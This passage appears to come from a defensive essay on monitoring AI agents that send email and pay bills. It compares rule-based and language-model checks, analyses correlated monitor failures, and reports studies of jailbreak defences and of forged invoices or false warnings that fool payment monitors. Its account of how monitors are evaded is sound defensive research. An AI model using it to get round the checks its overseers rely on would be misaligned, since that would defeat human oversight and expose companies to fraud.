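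LEANGUARD's central guarantee is a proof that the program allows a call only if the call satisfies the written rules. The proof assumes that the rules are right, that the data about the outside world is accurate and that every consequential call passes through LEANGUARD. The last assumption can fail through any of the paths that Toyoda and colleagues list.

### Choosing for an agent that sends email and pays bills

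Suppose a company wants to stop its office agent from paying the wrong people. The table compares four properties it could check.

| | Text toxicity | Tool name | Recipient's source | Cumulative amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does harm change it? | Rarely, because fraud can be polite | Only if the harm needs a tool that the task doesn't | Yes for a diverted payment, no for an altered bill or a duplicate | Yes for large thefts, no for small ones |
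| What does changing it cost an attacker? | Almost nothing | A harmful use of a permitted tool | Altering a record that the company accepts | Stealing less, or using several agents |
| Can the check observe it? | Yes | Yes, if the agent acts through tool calls | Only if the system records where values came from | Only with a shared record of payments |
| Is an alarm rare in harmless work? | Usually | No, if the agent's job is to pay bills | Yes, if the rules allow normal lookups | Depends on the limit |
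| Does it show in time? | Yes, but seldom for fraud | Yes | Yes | Only after earlier payments have gone |

Of the four properties, the recipient's source is the best one to check for diverted payments. The company should add a cumulative limit, which caps the loss from altered bills and anything else the source check misses. Paying each bill number only once would deal with duplicates. The tool's name is useful for removing tools that a task doesn't need and for deciding which calls to examine. Checking toxicity does almost nothing to prevent fraud, although the company may want to do it for other reasons, such as stopping the agent from insulting customers.

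For email, rules can check who receives a message and whether that person may read the attached file. They can't detect a lie in the message, so the company also needs a monitor that compares the message's claims with the company's records.

### How much does a second check add?

If two monitors miss shares p₁ and p₂ of harmful cases, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

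p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each miss 30% of harmful cases, the fraction that gets past both is 0.09 + 0.21ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Only 9% get past both when the misses are independent, but 21.6% do when the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, the second monitor catches just 28% of the harmful cases that the first one misses, compared with 70% under independence.

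*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reports correlations between the failures of seven jailbreak defences. Its researchers attacked each defence separately and compared which harmful requests succeeded. For the 15 pairs of defences that exclude the guard model, the correlations ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Two runs of the same attack on the undefended model had a correlation of 0.620. After the researchers adjusted for how easily the undefended model answered each request, the average correlation for the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171.

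The formula doesn't apply to these numbers, because it requires both monitors to judge the same inputs, and here each defence faced prompts written specially for it. In another test, all the defences faced the same 800 prompts, and two of the filters had a correlation of exactly 1 only because neither blocked any prompts. A defender should therefore also run the same prompts without any monitor, to find out whether two monitors share a weakness or do nothing.

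A defender learns more from attacking the whole system than from combining the results of separate tests. With six defences in place and no guard model, 57% of attacks succeeded, compared with 47% predicted from the separate tests and 65% against the best of the six alone. The researchers also attacked four pairs as complete systems, and none did better than its stronger member. The guard model let through only 3% of attacks from one search method but 19% from another that tried about a thirtieth as many prompts. Correlations and miss rates therefore apply to a set of monitors facing a particular attack, and may change when the attacker changes method.

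The second monitor should ideally check something different from the first. In Zanolini's study, reading the same record was a good predictor of which monitors failed together (rank correlation 0.70), while sharing a base model predicted almost nothing. The experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because a forged invoice reaches only the monitors that read invoices. But the design did not guarantee that the notes, which reached every monitor, would fail to get fraud reliably approved.

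Zanolini then compared ways of combining the monitors' verdicts. One rule approved a payment only if the monitors that approved it had read at least two different records. This rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule blocked 7.4%. Both approved about 0.1% of frauds. Voting blocked more correct payments because false warnings could cause many monitors to reject the same one.

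In one attack, a false warning left only two monitors that still usually approved correct payments, and both read the invoice. A forged invoice could make the same two approve a fraud, so no rule for combining the twelve verdicts could handle both cases. Zanolini added an ordinary program that compares the payment with the company's vendor record and can't be persuaded by text. With it, the two-record rule could handle every attack in the study. An attacker who forges two records would still succeed, and two records that draw on the same database protect no better than one.

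### One general judge or several narrow checks?

A general judge can respond to harms that nobody wrote a rule for. Claude Code's monitor has instructions to work out what a command will do, even when the agent hides the dangerous part in a script that it runs later. A rule based on command names would miss the hidden part. A judge also takes less work to set up than fixed rules. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules for 43 tools in three customer-service areas, and wrote descriptions of 199 tools for their second benchmark. In the ToolFence tests, a language model that judged every call was nearly as good as the fixed rules, though slower.

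The main disadvantage of a general judge is that nobody knows exactly which property it depends on. It may have learned to recognise harm, plain wording, or something that looks like consent. An attacker who finds the judge's weakness can exploit it for every kind of harm the judge covers. A narrow check has obvious gaps, but a defender can list them and test whether they are closed.

Narrow checks have a hidden cost as well, because their false alarms add up, as they do across the categories of a content filter.

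Anthropic now combines the two approaches. Its monitor still judges most commands in context, but it should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. The monitor often misjudges consent, and this rule means it doesn't have to judge consent for a decision where a mistake is hard to reverse. It must still detect that a command would send secrets outside, so it looks up the destination. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, it also receives a list of what would be lost.

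For most agents, combining fixed rules with a language-model judge is better than using either alone. Fixed rules suit harms that show up in the recipient, the amount or the order of events, and a judge suits text and situations that the rules don't cover. The judge should be able to add a block but not cancel one, because if the company decides by majority vote, a few misled language models can outvote the one program that checked the account number.

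### Doesn't the attack just move somewhere else?

Every check described here leaves some other way to do harm. Checks on recipients do not stop altered bills, and LEANGUARD does not stop false statements in replies. These gaps alone do not show that binding a check to a better property only changes the form of the next attack.

Blocking an attacker's easiest route gains nothing if another route is equally easy. An attacker will normally take the easiest route left, so an attack takes only as much work as that route requires. Suppose three routes to the same theft take 1, 5 and 50 hours of work. Blocking the 1-hour route raises the work required to 5 hours, and strengthening that block adds nothing until the defender deals with the 5-hour route. If there had been two 1-hour routes, blocking one would have left the theft at 1 hour of work.

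But the remaining routes are often harder or less profitable. Altering a supplier's invoice is harder than planting an account number in any web page. A spending limit may push a thief towards small amounts, which reduces the harm. Tong and colleagues also found that protection can extend beyond the property it was built on. Detectors trained with conserved features held fixed stayed robust against several real attacks, even ones that changed those features. Detectors trained against one real attack were fragile against others.

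Long attacks still got past ToolFence, so a defender should not assume that the next route will be difficult. After adding a check, the defender should give testers full knowledge of it and ask them to find the easiest attack that still works. The time they take and the money they could steal measure progress better than the number of old attacks that now fail.
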